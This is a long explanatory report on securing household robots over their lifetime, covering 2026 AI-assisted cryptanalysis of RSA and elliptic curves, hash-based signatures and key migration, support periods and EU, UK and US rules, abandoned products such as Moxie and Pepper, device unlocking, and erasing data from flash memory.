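In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found while working with cryptographers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one weakness makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

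Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the research it covers cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion requests. If those requests have to go to the machine that holds the signing key, the forgery method poses little threat to firmware. A maker that signs three releases a week would take about 26 million years to answer that many. Factoring is the greater danger to firmware because it needs only the public key.

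Keys of this size were already outdated. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how, in September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit RSA number. The same month, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) covered another technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of larger keys in some uses. A boot ROM that trusts a 1,024-bit key no longer gives adequate protection, but none of these results comes close to breaking a 2,048-bit key.

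### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It urged the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement from the same day, in which the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms.

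Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies haven't broken any encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Axios hadn't verified the claim.

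Cryptographers have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, but temporarily accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys. He concludes that 256-bit curves, including the very common P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the list might look the same without a new attack.

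Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that Google's Chrome browser is about to stop trusting P-256 for the keys that issue website certificates, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA for them. Cryptographers had considered P-256 the stronger of the two, about equal to 3,072-bit RSA. This evidence from outside the NSA makes Valsorda's reading more likely, though the cost of an attack on P-256 remains secret. Even without knowing that cost, a robot maker can decide that it should replace any 1,024-bit RSA first and P-256 next.

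Anthropic's separate result on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, was published on 30 November and is much less urgent. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) explains that the attack requires a quantum computer and beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin jokes that the computer would have to be larger than the universe. Anthropic still recommends ML-DSA.

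However, a newer algorithm isn't necessarily safer. HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in it. In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) reports that the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest test version fell from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it, but a chipmaker that had already built it into a boot ROM couldn't have removed it from the chips it had made.

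### Signatures made from hashes

LMS and XMSS depend only on a hash function, not on lattices. To sign one byte, a value from 0 to 255, the signer picks a secret number and hashes it 255 times. The final result goes into the public key. To sign the value 100, the signer releases the result of the 100th hash. The verifier hashes it 155 more times and checks that the result matches the public key.

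Anyone could hash the released number once more to turn a signature for the byte 100 into one for 101. The signer therefore also signs a checksum that falls whenever a byte rises. To sign the lower checksum, a forger would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Signing a 32-byte hash of an update takes 32 hash chains, plus two for the checksum.

The signer can use each set of chains only once. A second signature would reveal other points on the chains, and an attacker could combine the earliest points to sign a different file. In LMS, the signer therefore prepares many sets in advance and hashes their public keys together in pairs, forming a tree, until one number remains. That number becomes the robot maker's long-term public key. A tree with ten levels of pairing holds 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, one-time keys.

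The published standards fix the sizes below, and the numbers of hashes are averages calculated from the same standards.

| Method | Public key | Signature | Work to check a signature | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | Short calculation with very large numbers | No fixed limit |
| ML-DSA, largest version | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Arithmetic on lists of 256 numbers | No fixed limit |
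| LMS, height 10, compact | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 4,400 hashes | 1,024 |
| LMS, height 10, faster | 56 bytes | 2,508 bytes | 500 hashes | 1,024 |
| XMSS, height 10 | 68 bytes | 2,500 bytes | 1,800 hashes | 1,024 |

Speed hardly matters for updates, because the 4,400 hashes take about as much work as hashing a 280-kilobyte file, and the robot has to hash gigabytes of weights anyway. Memory can matter more. A straightforward program for the largest version of ML-DSA keeps a 56-kilobyte table in working memory, although a careful programmer can calculate the table in pieces. An LMS check needs little more than the signature and the hash circuit that many chips already have. XMSS offers little advantage over LMS here, since it requires more hashing for a signature of about the same size.

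LMS suits a boot ROM because its verification code is small and relies on a hash function that secure boot already needs. ML-DSA is better for attestation, where the robot itself signs, because an LMS key can produce only a limited number of signatures. A robot that sent one signed report a day would use up a key with 1,024 signatures in less than three years.

A third hash-based method, SLH-DSA, has no practical limit on the number of signatures, but even the shortest signatures in the 2024 standard take 7,856 bytes. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* reports that OpenTitan, an open design for security chips, has included a complete SLH-DSA signature check in its boot ROM since the first samples of its Earl Grey chip. OpenTitan's designers accepted larger signatures to avoid having to keep count of them.

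### Running out of signatures

A maker that signs three software images a week for 15 years needs 2,340 signatures (3 × 52 × 15). A tree of height 10 would run out of signatures after 341 weeks, about six and a half years. The robots would still work, but the maker couldn't sign another security fix with that key.

| Remedy | Signatures available | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of height 15 | 32,768 | 160 more bytes in each signature |
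| Three trees of height 10 | 3,072 | Three key slots in every robot |
| One tree that signs the keys of others | 1,048,576 | Signatures of nearly 3,000 bytes |
| One signature a week on a list of all three images | 1,024, of which 780 needed | All three images must be ready together |

The taller tree is the simplest choice. At three signatures a week it would last 210 years, with enough signatures to spare for test versions and emergencies. But the maker has to choose it before burning the key's hash into the fuses, because the tree can't be made taller afterwards.

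Backups are harder because if the signing machine fails and the maker restores last month's copy, the machine may reuse one-time keys, which could let an attacker forge an update. It is safer to split the tree evenly between two machines and never copy either half. If the first machine fails, the maker loses that machine's unused keys and continues with the second machine's 16,384 keys.

### Moving a fleet to the new algorithm

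The NSA's advisory begins with an inventory. The maker of a household robot has to list every signature check and find out where the program that performs each one is stored.

| What the robot has to trust | Program that checks it | Can an update change the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| First bootloader | Boot ROM | No |
| Operating system | Bootloader | Yes, with some risk of a failed start |
| Updates and model weights | Update program | Yes |
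| Cloud service | Network software | Yes |
| Arm controller's firmware | Controller's own bootloader | Often not |

The inventory also has to cover the keys the robot uses to prove its own identity. TPMs are separate security chips that store such keys, and Garrett notes that most of those more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256.

Next, the maker creates the new keys and signs every release with both algorithms. Old robots check the signature they understand, and updated robots check both. Encryption Consulting calls such parallel signing the practical approach today, because most platforms can't yet recognise post-quantum signatures. When a robot requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both algorithms, so a flaw like HAWK's in one of them isn't enough. If the robot accepted either signature, the attacker would only have to break the weaker algorithm.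 The two signatures together take about 5 kilobytes, which is trivial next to an 8-gigabyte model.

The robot also needs somewhere to keep the second key. The update program can store it in ordinary protected memory, and the maker delivers it in a release signed with the old key. The boot ROM needs a spare fuse slot for the new key's hash and a built-in program for the new algorithm, both of which a chip designer has to provide before manufacture. The NSA advises buyers to make sure systems have enough spare memory and processing power for later algorithms.

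A robot should switch to the new signature algorithm only after it has verified a real release signed with it, started from that release and confirmed that it works. The robot then stops accepting releases that carry only the old signature. Rollback protection has to block the earlier update program, or an attacker could reinstall it and use a forged old signature. As with any risky update, a canary group should go first. If half of the remaining robots switch every 30 days, about ten robots in a fleet of 10,000 will still be waiting to switch after 300 days.

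The maker can then retire the old key. Each robot has to delete the old public key or burn a fuse that disables it. Destroying the maker's copy of the secret key isn't enough, because an attacker who can break the algorithm can calculate it again. Valsorda says authentication is secure only when no vulnerable key remains trusted. Robots that were in a warehouse during the switch still need a last release signed with the old key. Once attackers can forge signatures, a technician has to install that release in person.

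R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) says that some of these steps have to happen in order, that the whole list will take months or years, and that trying to finish immediately would cause failures. It also reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required US government certification by September. Starting the inventory now costs little, but a rushed bootloader change could disable more robots than any attack has so far.

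### Devices that can't follow

New software can still make a robot much safer if its boot ROM can verify only RSA signatures. The robot's update program can require ML-DSA signatures on everything that arrives over the network. The bootloader can also lock its own storage early in each startup so that the operating system can't overwrite it. A remote attacker who forged an RSA signature would then have no way to deliver it. Someone who opened the robot could still write a forged bootloader directly to the memory chip, but only one robot at a time.

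| Device | What the maker or operator can do |
|---|---|
| Boot ROM has a post-quantum check | Switch completely |
| Boot ROM has only older methods, but other software can change | Use ML-DSA for updates, lock the boot software, and choose 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 at start-up if the chip allows it |
| Small controller has no room for the new check | Have the main computer check its updates and block every other route to it |
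| Boot ROM accepts only 1,024-bit RSA | Isolate the device and replace the board |
| Device can't install updates | Isolate or replace it |

How soon to replace hardware depends on what a broken key would give an attacker. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, an attacker who wants to impersonate one robot will attack the chip instead, so a P-256 identity key isn't yet the robot's weakest point. The maker's update key is worth far more to an attacker. Even if breaking it cost a million dollars, that would be only $100 per robot in a fleet of 10,000.

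A maker with a limited budget should therefore first replace the keys that command the whole fleet, and the individual identity keys later. New robots shouldn't add to the problem. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). No such rule protects buyers of household robots, and they usually can't find out which signatures a robot's boot ROM will accept.

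## How long support lasts, and what happens when it ends

Every repair described so far depends on the maker still building and signing updates. The support period is how long the maker commits to supplying security fixes. If a robot outlasts its support period, it keeps working, but nobody fixes the flaws that people continue to find in it.

### Four different endings

Makers usually withdraw from a product in stages. At the end of sale, the maker stops selling new units, and at the end of support, it stops issuing fixes. At the end of cloud service, it switches off the servers, which can disable a machine that otherwise works. The end of use comes when the last owner gives up the machine.

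| Product | End of sale | End of support | End of cloud service | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Leap 1 headset | 31 December 2022 | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | Same day, unless someone unlocks it |
| Moxie children's robot | December 2024 | December 2024 | By 30 January 2025 | Some units still work |
| Pepper humanoid | 2024 | Updates stopped by June 2025 | Uncertain | Still in use in February 2026 |

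After support ends, a machine that is still in use becomes steadily easier to attack. If its cloud service ends while the machine is still in use, the owner also loses functions they paid for. People who buy late get the shortest support. Someone who bought a Magic Leap 1 on its last day of sale had two years of support, while a buyer in 2018 had six.

### Promised support and working life

*Missing, Present and Conflicting* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán) examined about 34,000 product pages for cameras, printers, speakers, televisions and watches in European online shops. Where pages gave a support period, it ranged from one to eight years and was generally longest for televisions.

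People keep their devices for longer than that. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which users expected connected devices to last about ten years on average, and another that found more than two million unsupported devices still in use. The British consumer group Which? found that HP guaranteed three years of support for printers with an estimated life of 13 years, according to DIGIT.

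*Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a Japanese service that checks people's home networks, found 42 unsupported models still connected. They included 14 NEC router models that went on sale between 2010 and 2016 and five Panasonic camera models from 2007 to 2012. Many users dealt with the problem after learning that their device had lost support, though people who ask for a security check are probably more careful than most.

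Larger machines last longer still. The average car on American roads, including new ones, is more than 12 years old. Hospitals often keep scanners and other large equipment for a decade or more. Pepper gives an early indication for humanoid robots. Its production ended in 2020 or 2021, so every Pepper still working in 2026 is at least four years old.

Even eight years of support would cover only about half of a 15-year working life. If support lasted five years, 10,000 robots that all stayed in use would spend their last ten years without it. If a serious flaw became public on the day support ended, they would accumulate 36.5 million device-days of exposure, compared with 1.33 million for the flaw in the earlier example, which the maker took 90 days to fix.

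Buyers often can't find out how long a device will be supported. Vetrivel and colleagues found a support period on 0.4% of Amazon's product pages and none of the Temu pages they checked. A regulator has required Dutch shops to publish the period since 2020, and they gave it for 15% to 92% of devices, depending on the shop and device type. But shops, makers and an official EU database often gave different periods for the same model. In the United States, the FTC's *Smart device makers' failure to provide software updates may leave you smarting* reports that nearly 89% of the makers' web pages for 184 products didn't disclose a period.

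### The phone app can lose support too

A robot's phone app needs fixes as much as the robot does. Kang and colleagues collected 61,500 Android apps for connected devices that had disappeared from Google's app store or gone two years without an update. Of these apps, 73.6% contained software libraries with published flaws.

Every app also referred to at least one internet address that the researchers considered at risk, because it no longer responded, had changed owner or was on a blocklist. A change of owner is the most worrying of these, because when a maker stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can register it, and an app that still uses the name may send them data about the household. The maker can prevent this at very little cost by keeping the name registered for as long as people use the app.

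These figures overstate the danger to the average owner. An app can contain a faulty library without using the faulty part, and data sent to a dead address may reach no one. About nine in ten of the apps were no longer in the store, so some may have few users. In a manual check of a sample of 100, a third were not companion apps. Only 30 of the 1,000 most installed apps sent data to addresses that no longer worked properly, but those 1,000 are the apps that most people have.

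### What European and British law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. It does not cover cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. The rules for cars include UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates.

The Act requires a maker to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The support period has to reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, so a robot built to last 15 years should get much more than five. But the maker sets the period itself, and may consider what competitors offer and how long its suppliers support the main components. A robot maker whose chip supplier ends support after seven years can therefore argue for stopping then too. Regulators can ask for the maker's reasoning,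 and the European Commission can set longer minimums for types of product whose support periods are too short.

The maker must tell buyers the month and year support ends. It must keep each security update available for at least ten years after issuing it, which helps the owner of a robot that has been in storage. Where technically feasible, it must also provide security fixes separately from new features.

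The maker has a separate duty to report flaws that attackers are already using. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It doesn't have to report a flaw that a researcher found in good faith and nobody has exploited, so Laflamme's work on the Unitree G1 wouldn't have triggered the duty.

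The EU's AI Act adds a duty to secure AI systems it classes as high-risk, including against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting this duty where the two overlap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty, and the new dates are in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

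| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| UK product security law | Publish a minimum support period | 29 April 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report flaws under attack, including in products already sold | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Resist attacks, including those on the model | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Support new products for at least five years, with some exceptions | 11 December 2027 |
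| AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | Resist attacks, including those on the model | 2 August 2028 |

Many robots will follow a different regulatory route. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the July change moves the main technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine into the EU's machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add them through further legislation, so robot makers can't read the final text yet.

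British law requires makers to publish a support period but lets them choose its length. Breaking the law can cost a company £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Days after the law took effect, Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* found no published policy for 29 of 128 brands and got no reply from them. Some other brands promised just one year of support. Which? later judged that 248 of 282 listings on online marketplaces broke the rule, mostly because the product had no brand and therefore no website on which to publish a support period (*Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*). In February 2026, the government told Parliament that it had no plans for a minimum period for smart home technology (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

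Publishing an end date for support helps careful buyers, and the Dutch figures show that shops will provide one when a regulator insists. It doesn't help people who already own the product or buy it second-hand. A minimum support period protects them too, but only while the maker stays in business. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it stops operating, but the Act can't make a company with no money or engineers keep fixing its robots.

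### An American trade rule that could stop updates

The law may also forbid an update that a maker is willing to send. Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a threat to national security, so new models can't be approved. The FCC (2026) cites the government's concern that foreign spies could use the robots' data or take control of the robots. Owners can keep the robots they have, and shops can go on selling models that the FCC had already approved. The US Department of War can also exempt a product.

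According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule covers robots that move on the ground, have sensors and a network connection, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds including any docking station. That seems to include many robot vacuums, as well as humanoids and robot dogs. The rule excludes vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Drones are listed separately.

Manufacturers can normally make certain changes to an approved device, including software updates, without applying for a new approval. In October 2025, the FCC stopped allowing this for listed equipment. Adding robots to the list later would therefore have blocked even security fixes for machines already in people's homes.

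The FCC suspended that effect on the same day. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. These include security fixes and changes that keep a device working with new operating systems. The maker still has to submit test results for some changes. It is less clear whether new weights that give a robot a new skill, such as cooking, would qualify.

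The waiver lasts two years and five months. A robot bought just before the listing and built to last 15 years would have about 12 and a half years of use left when the waiver could expire. The FCC may well extend it, as it did for foreign-made drones, whose first waiver would have run out in January 2027. Until it does, a maker can't promise American buyers longer support with any certainty.

For robots already in use, allowing updates from a distrusted foreign maker is better than blocking them. Blocking updates would close what may be the maker's easiest way to take control of the robots, but it would leave them open to everyone who learns of their unfixed flaws, as well as to the maker. An operator who can't accept the maker's access should disconnect or replace the robot.

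### Three makers that withdrew

Magic Leap launched its first augmented-reality headset in 2018 at $2,300. The company later told customers that the headset and its apps would "cease to function" on 31 December 2024, according to UploadVR's *Magic Leap 1 AR Headsets Will "Cease To Function" After 2024*. A former manager said he understood that the headset ran a security check with the cloud every six months and couldn't work without it. According to Magic Leap's support page, updates and cloud services have ended. No other company took over. The bootloader flaws that Katze found while trying to revive the headsets will probably remain, because only Magic Leap could issue a signed fix and it no longer updates them.

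Moxie was a talking robot for children. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* reported on 10 December 2024 that its maker, Embodied, was closing and expected the robots to stop working within days. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied blamed an investor who had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. The company ended repairs and the parents' app, offered no refunds, and told owners that nobody could reproduce its cloud services locally.

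Within weeks, Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that did much of what the company had called impossible. It lets a family run a server for the robot on their own computer. They first had to install a final update from Embodied's servers, which were due to close by 30 January 2025. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* warned that many owners might have missed the deadline or been unable to complete the set-up.

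The rescued robots still had no source of security fixes, because Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* ruled out patches and support and made no guarantee about security. That left parents responsible for a networked machine that listens to their children. Embodied had promised to delete the children's data when it dissolved, but its terms also allowed the data to pass to a buyer. An unrelated company has since acquired the rights to Moxie and reactivates old robots for a monthly subscription. It says it didn't receive the families' data.

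The French company Aldebaran had sold about 20,000 of its small NAO humanoids and 17,000 of the larger Pepper before it became insolvent in February 2025. Many of the Peppers belonged to universities. *Aldebaran insolvency process*, from heise online, reported that software updates for Pepper had stopped and that universities feared losing the cloud service they thought the robot needed. In May, a spokesperson said there were no plans to switch off cloud support, according to an article reposted by WordDisk. The company closed on 2 June.

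Aldebaran's *Contact us* page became a farewell notice that referred Pepper's owners to SoftBank Robotics and offered NAO's owners software to download and install by hand. The Chinese company Maxvision bought Aldebaran's equipment and materials at auction for €900,000, according to Eurofound's *Aldebaran, Bankruptcy in France* (2025). The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025) reports that the deal included technology and intellectual property for both robots. Because SoftBank Robotics owned Pepper, the deal left it unclear who was responsible for that robot's security.

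Maxvision founded a French subsidiary, Maxtronics, on 28 August to continue NAO's development and support. For the 87 days between the closure and that date, NAO's owners had no dedicated company to fix new flaws. Maxtronics' *Support center NAO6* lists a new software version from March 2026, nine months after the closure. That version requires Maxtronics' cloud service.

The fears about Pepper were partly wrong. A University of Amsterdam (2026) laboratory log from February 2026 recorded staff connecting to a Pepper over a local network and noted that the successor company offered the robot's system software for download. This does not show whether its cloud functions survived. A robot that a laboratory can still log into and program is useful for research, but it may keep every flaw it had when the updates stopped.

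### Keeping a robot safe without its maker

Letting the robot work locally has the best record of any remedy, since it kept some Moxies running. It also removes the risk from flaws in the maker's cloud. But Embodied had to build its local version while it was going out of business, and parents had to set up a server to use it. A maker can avoid this by including a local mode from the start. It can test that mode by disconnecting a robot for longer than the longest interval between its cloud checks, which was reportedly six months for the Magic Leap headset.

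Releasing the source code would let other people find and correct flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages but doesn't require makers to consider publishing the code when support ends, or giving it to a company that promises to maintain it. The maker may not have the right to publish its suppliers' libraries or a model built on somebody else's weights. A larger problem is that secure boot rejects any program without the maker's signature. Unless the maker also provides a way to install corrected versions, publishing the code lets attackers look for flaws that owners can't fix.

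A third party could hold the maker's signing key and release or use it if the maker fails. This arrangement, called escrow, would let a new company send signed fixes to robots already in homes. It would also give thieves another place to steal the key to the whole fleet. Requiring several organisations to approve each signature, as with Uptane's Root keys, would reduce that risk. The contract has to be in place before the maker gets into financial trouble, because an insolvency administrator may otherwise sell the keys with the other assets. Anyone who buys the keys and servers can send software to every robot that still accepts them.

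Neither code nor keys pay for engineers. Suppose that maintaining one robot's software costs $500,000 a year, including test machines and servers.

| Robots still in use | Cost per robot per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $50 |
| 1,500,000 | $0.33 |

For a fleet of 10,000, ten extra years of support would cost $500 per robot, or 2.5% of the price of a $20,000 humanoid. The maker could collect this at sale and put it in a fund that its creditors can't reach. This works less well for products that sell badly, because fewer robots share the cost, and the makers of such products tend to fail. The cost per robot also rises as owners scrap theirs.

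If nobody will maintain the software, the maker can send a final update that turns off the device's networking. This prevents attacks over the internet and radio, but a robot whose model runs in the cloud becomes useless, and a medical device might lose an alarm that somebody relies on. A safer update turns networking off by default but lets the owner turn it back on with a physical switch after seeing a clear warning.

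A final update also takes time to reach every device. Moxie's owners had 51 days between the Axios report and the last possible date for the shutdown. If half of the robots without the update install it every 30 days, 31% will still lack it after 51 days. Getting below 1% takes about 200 days. A maker should therefore prepare its final update while its finances are healthy and set aside enough money to run the download server for most of a year.

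### Unlocking abandoned devices

Unlocking a device means making it accept software that its maker hasn't signed. Katze began her work because she objected to Magic Leap turning working headsets into waste to sell newer ones. The owner of an unlocked device can remove a check that relies on a defunct cloud service, repair a flaw or replace the operating system. Researchers can inspect software they couldn't examine before. If the maker has permanently stopped supporting a device, the lock prevents anyone else from providing fixes.

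Unlocking an abandoned device can put other people at risk if their devices rely on the same lock. Katze found a permanent flaw in a chip that Tesla also used in its driver-assistance computers, so a method for reviving an abandoned headset also weakened the security of hardware in cars on the road. Makers reuse chips, bootloaders and sometimes keys across products, and attackers can use a published method just as owners can. An unlocked robot can also hurt someone if its new software removes a speed limit, or spy on a buyer who doesn't know that a previous owner altered it.

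Much of this danger comes from unlocking devices by force, which requires exploiting a flaw. A maker can instead provide an official way to unlock each device, as many phone makers do, without revealing a weakness that works on another product. The robot would accept a signed permission that names its model, but only while someone holds down a button inside the case. It would then erase its stored secrets and add the new owner's key to its list. Its attestation reports would show that it was unlocked, so a fleet service could refuse to trust it.

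While it is still in business, the maker can sign the permission to unlock its robots and leave it with a third party, who publishes it when support ends. This is much safer than handing over the signing key, because a thief who stole the permission early could unlock only robots they physically had and couldn't use it to send software to the fleet. The robot shouldn't unlock itself on a fixed date, because an attacker could set its clock forward.

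Official unlocking would remove the motive that Katze described, and a researcher with lawful access has less need to break the security of a chip that millions of other people use. Thieves and rivals would still have their own reasons to look for flaws. The case for unlocking is strong once support has ended. Before then, a maker can reasonably refuse to unlock a household robot, though research laboratories often need the access. Maxtronics now lets NAO's users choose between an open platform and secured communication. Whatever the owner installs, the force and speed limits in the motor controller should stay locked, because visitors and children haven't agreed to the risk.

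## Erasing data, keys and models

An old robot still holds the data it collected in its owner's home. Sanitisation means making stored data impossible to recover with a stated level of effort, and on an AI device it has to cover much more than video files. Giese and Noubir (2021), in *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, found that even a small smart speaker stores Wi-Fi passwords, account tokens, the owner's name and a model of the owner's voice. Its logs also list nearby Wi-Fi access points, which can reveal where the owner lived. A household robot also has cameras, maps and a larger model.

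| What the robot holds | What someone could do with it | Can anyone make it useless without erasing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi passwords | Join the home network | Yes, by changing the password |
| Account tokens | Act as the owner in the cloud | Yes, if the service cancels them |
| The robot's identity key | Impersonate the robot | Yes, if the maker withdraws its certificate |
| Recordings, floor plans and conversation memory | Learn about the household | No |
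| Models adapted to the owner | Learn about the owner's voice, face or habits | No |
| The maker's weights | Copy the product or look for weaknesses | No |

For people who can't reset a device, Rapid7's *Out With the Old, In With the New* (2025) recommends changing the Wi-Fi network's name and password and the account password. The old ones stored on the device are then useless. Recordings and maps can't be invalidated this way, so the robot has to erase them.

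### Why deleted data stays in flash memory

Most small devices store data in flash memory, which can't overwrite data in place. A flash chip writes in units called pages but can erase only whole blocks of pages. In the chip that Giese and Noubir studied most closely, each page had 9,040 bytes and each block had 256 pages. Changing a 310-byte file of Wi-Fi settings in place would therefore mean erasing and rewriting about 2.3 megabytes.

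Every erasure also wears out the block a little. The chip's controller, a small processor that manages the memory, therefore writes the new version of a file to an empty page and marks the old page as invalid. This practice, called wear levelling, spreads the wear across the chip. The old version stays in the memory until the controller erases that block, which may not happen for a long time. The robot's operating system can't access the old page, but someone who bypasses the controller can read it.

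The controller also creates copies when it gathers the useful pages from several blocks into a new one. Ahn and Lee (2022) explain in *Security of IoT Device* that the original blocks keep their contents for a while, and warn that an attacker who took over the controller could use it to read those blocks without opening the device.

Giese and Noubir measured how long deleted data lasts. They filled a new chip with 200 small files, each containing a recognisable pattern, then formatted the data area to imitate a factory reset. They then repeatedly wrote 200 megabytes of random data and waited 15 minutes for the controller to clean up. Many patterns survived, especially from files that had changed before the reset. The controller erased more blocks when left idle for several hours, but people usually unplug a device soon after resetting it.

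The chips do have a command for this problem. Many devices use eMMC, a standard for packages that combine flash memory with a controller. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways a device can instruct such a package to remove data.

| Command | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|
| Erase or Trim | Treat the data as gone, and physically erase it whenever convenient |
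| Discard | The same, except that it may still return some of the old data |
| Secure Erase or Secure Trim | Purge the chosen data and its copies (later versions of the standard drop both commands) |
| Sanitize | Remove everything in the areas that software can no longer reach |

Every eMMC chip that Giese and Noubir found was recent enough to support Sanitize, but none of the devices used it or Secure Trim. The makers could have added Sanitize to the factory reset in a software update.

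### Used smart speakers after a factory reset

Giese and Noubir bought 86 used Echo Dots on eBay and at flea markets between July 2019 and November 2020. To protect the previous owners, they used a program that checked for Wi-Fi passwords and other private data without extracting them.

| Where they bought the speakers | Total | Not reset | Reset | Never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, United States, working | 38 | 24 | 13 | 1 |
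| eBay, United States, broken | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Flea markets, United States | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| eBay, Germany, working | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| eBay, Netherlands, working | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

By these figures, 57 of the 86 speakers (66%) had not been reset, although the paper's text gives 61%. Some owners may have tried but let go of the button too early. A reset requires holding it for 25 seconds, but the light turns orange after 10 to 15 seconds, when the speaker has only entered its Wi-Fi set-up mode and has not erased anything.

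All 13 broken speakers still held their data, because an owner can't reset a speaker that won't switch on. Most had only a faulty power supply or connector, and two had a damaged circuit board.

Giese and Noubir also recovered traces from speakers that previous owners had reset. They don't report how many of the 24 contained traces, so the study gives no recovery rate for a proper reset. On their own test speakers, they found 22 to 37 copies of the Wi-Fi settings file scattered across the memory, both before and after resets. They also bought two reset Echo Show 5 displays and a reset Fire TV player, and found traces on all three.

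Amazon reproduced the results and was working on a fix when the paper appeared. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-37436* rates the flaw's severity at only 4.2 out of 10. The speakers were from a generation released in 2018, and newer products may erase data more reliably. But the causes, unencrypted storage and a reset that doesn't use the chip's Sanitize command, could affect any device with flash memory.

### Old data on new USB drives

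Recyclers sometimes remove working memory chips from discarded electronics and sell them to manufacturers. Schneider and colleagues examined 614 cheap USB drives sold as new and recovered data from 75 of them (12%). They attributed the data on 73 of these drives to recycled chips. The other two contained identical photographs, probably from a factory test.

Some of the chips came from smart televisions, printers and a voice recorder. One drive held 10,298 images, most of them private, and another held a recording of a private conversation in Chinese. The researchers found no reliable way to identify a recycled chip from the outside.

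Nobody knows whether the previous owners had tried to erase anything, so the study doesn't test factory resets. The team deliberately bought the cheapest drives it could find, mostly in 2018, and the data was concentrated in batches from three suppliers, so the 12% isn't a rate for USB drives in general. Still, the study shows that taking a robot to a recycler doesn't guarantee that its data is destroyed, since the memory may end up in someone else's product.

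### Clear, purge and destroy

Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-88, is the current US guideline. The public draft of July 2025 defines three levels of sanitisation. NIST published the final version on 26 September and says it leaves the details of most techniques to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, but adds guidance on destroying encryption keys.

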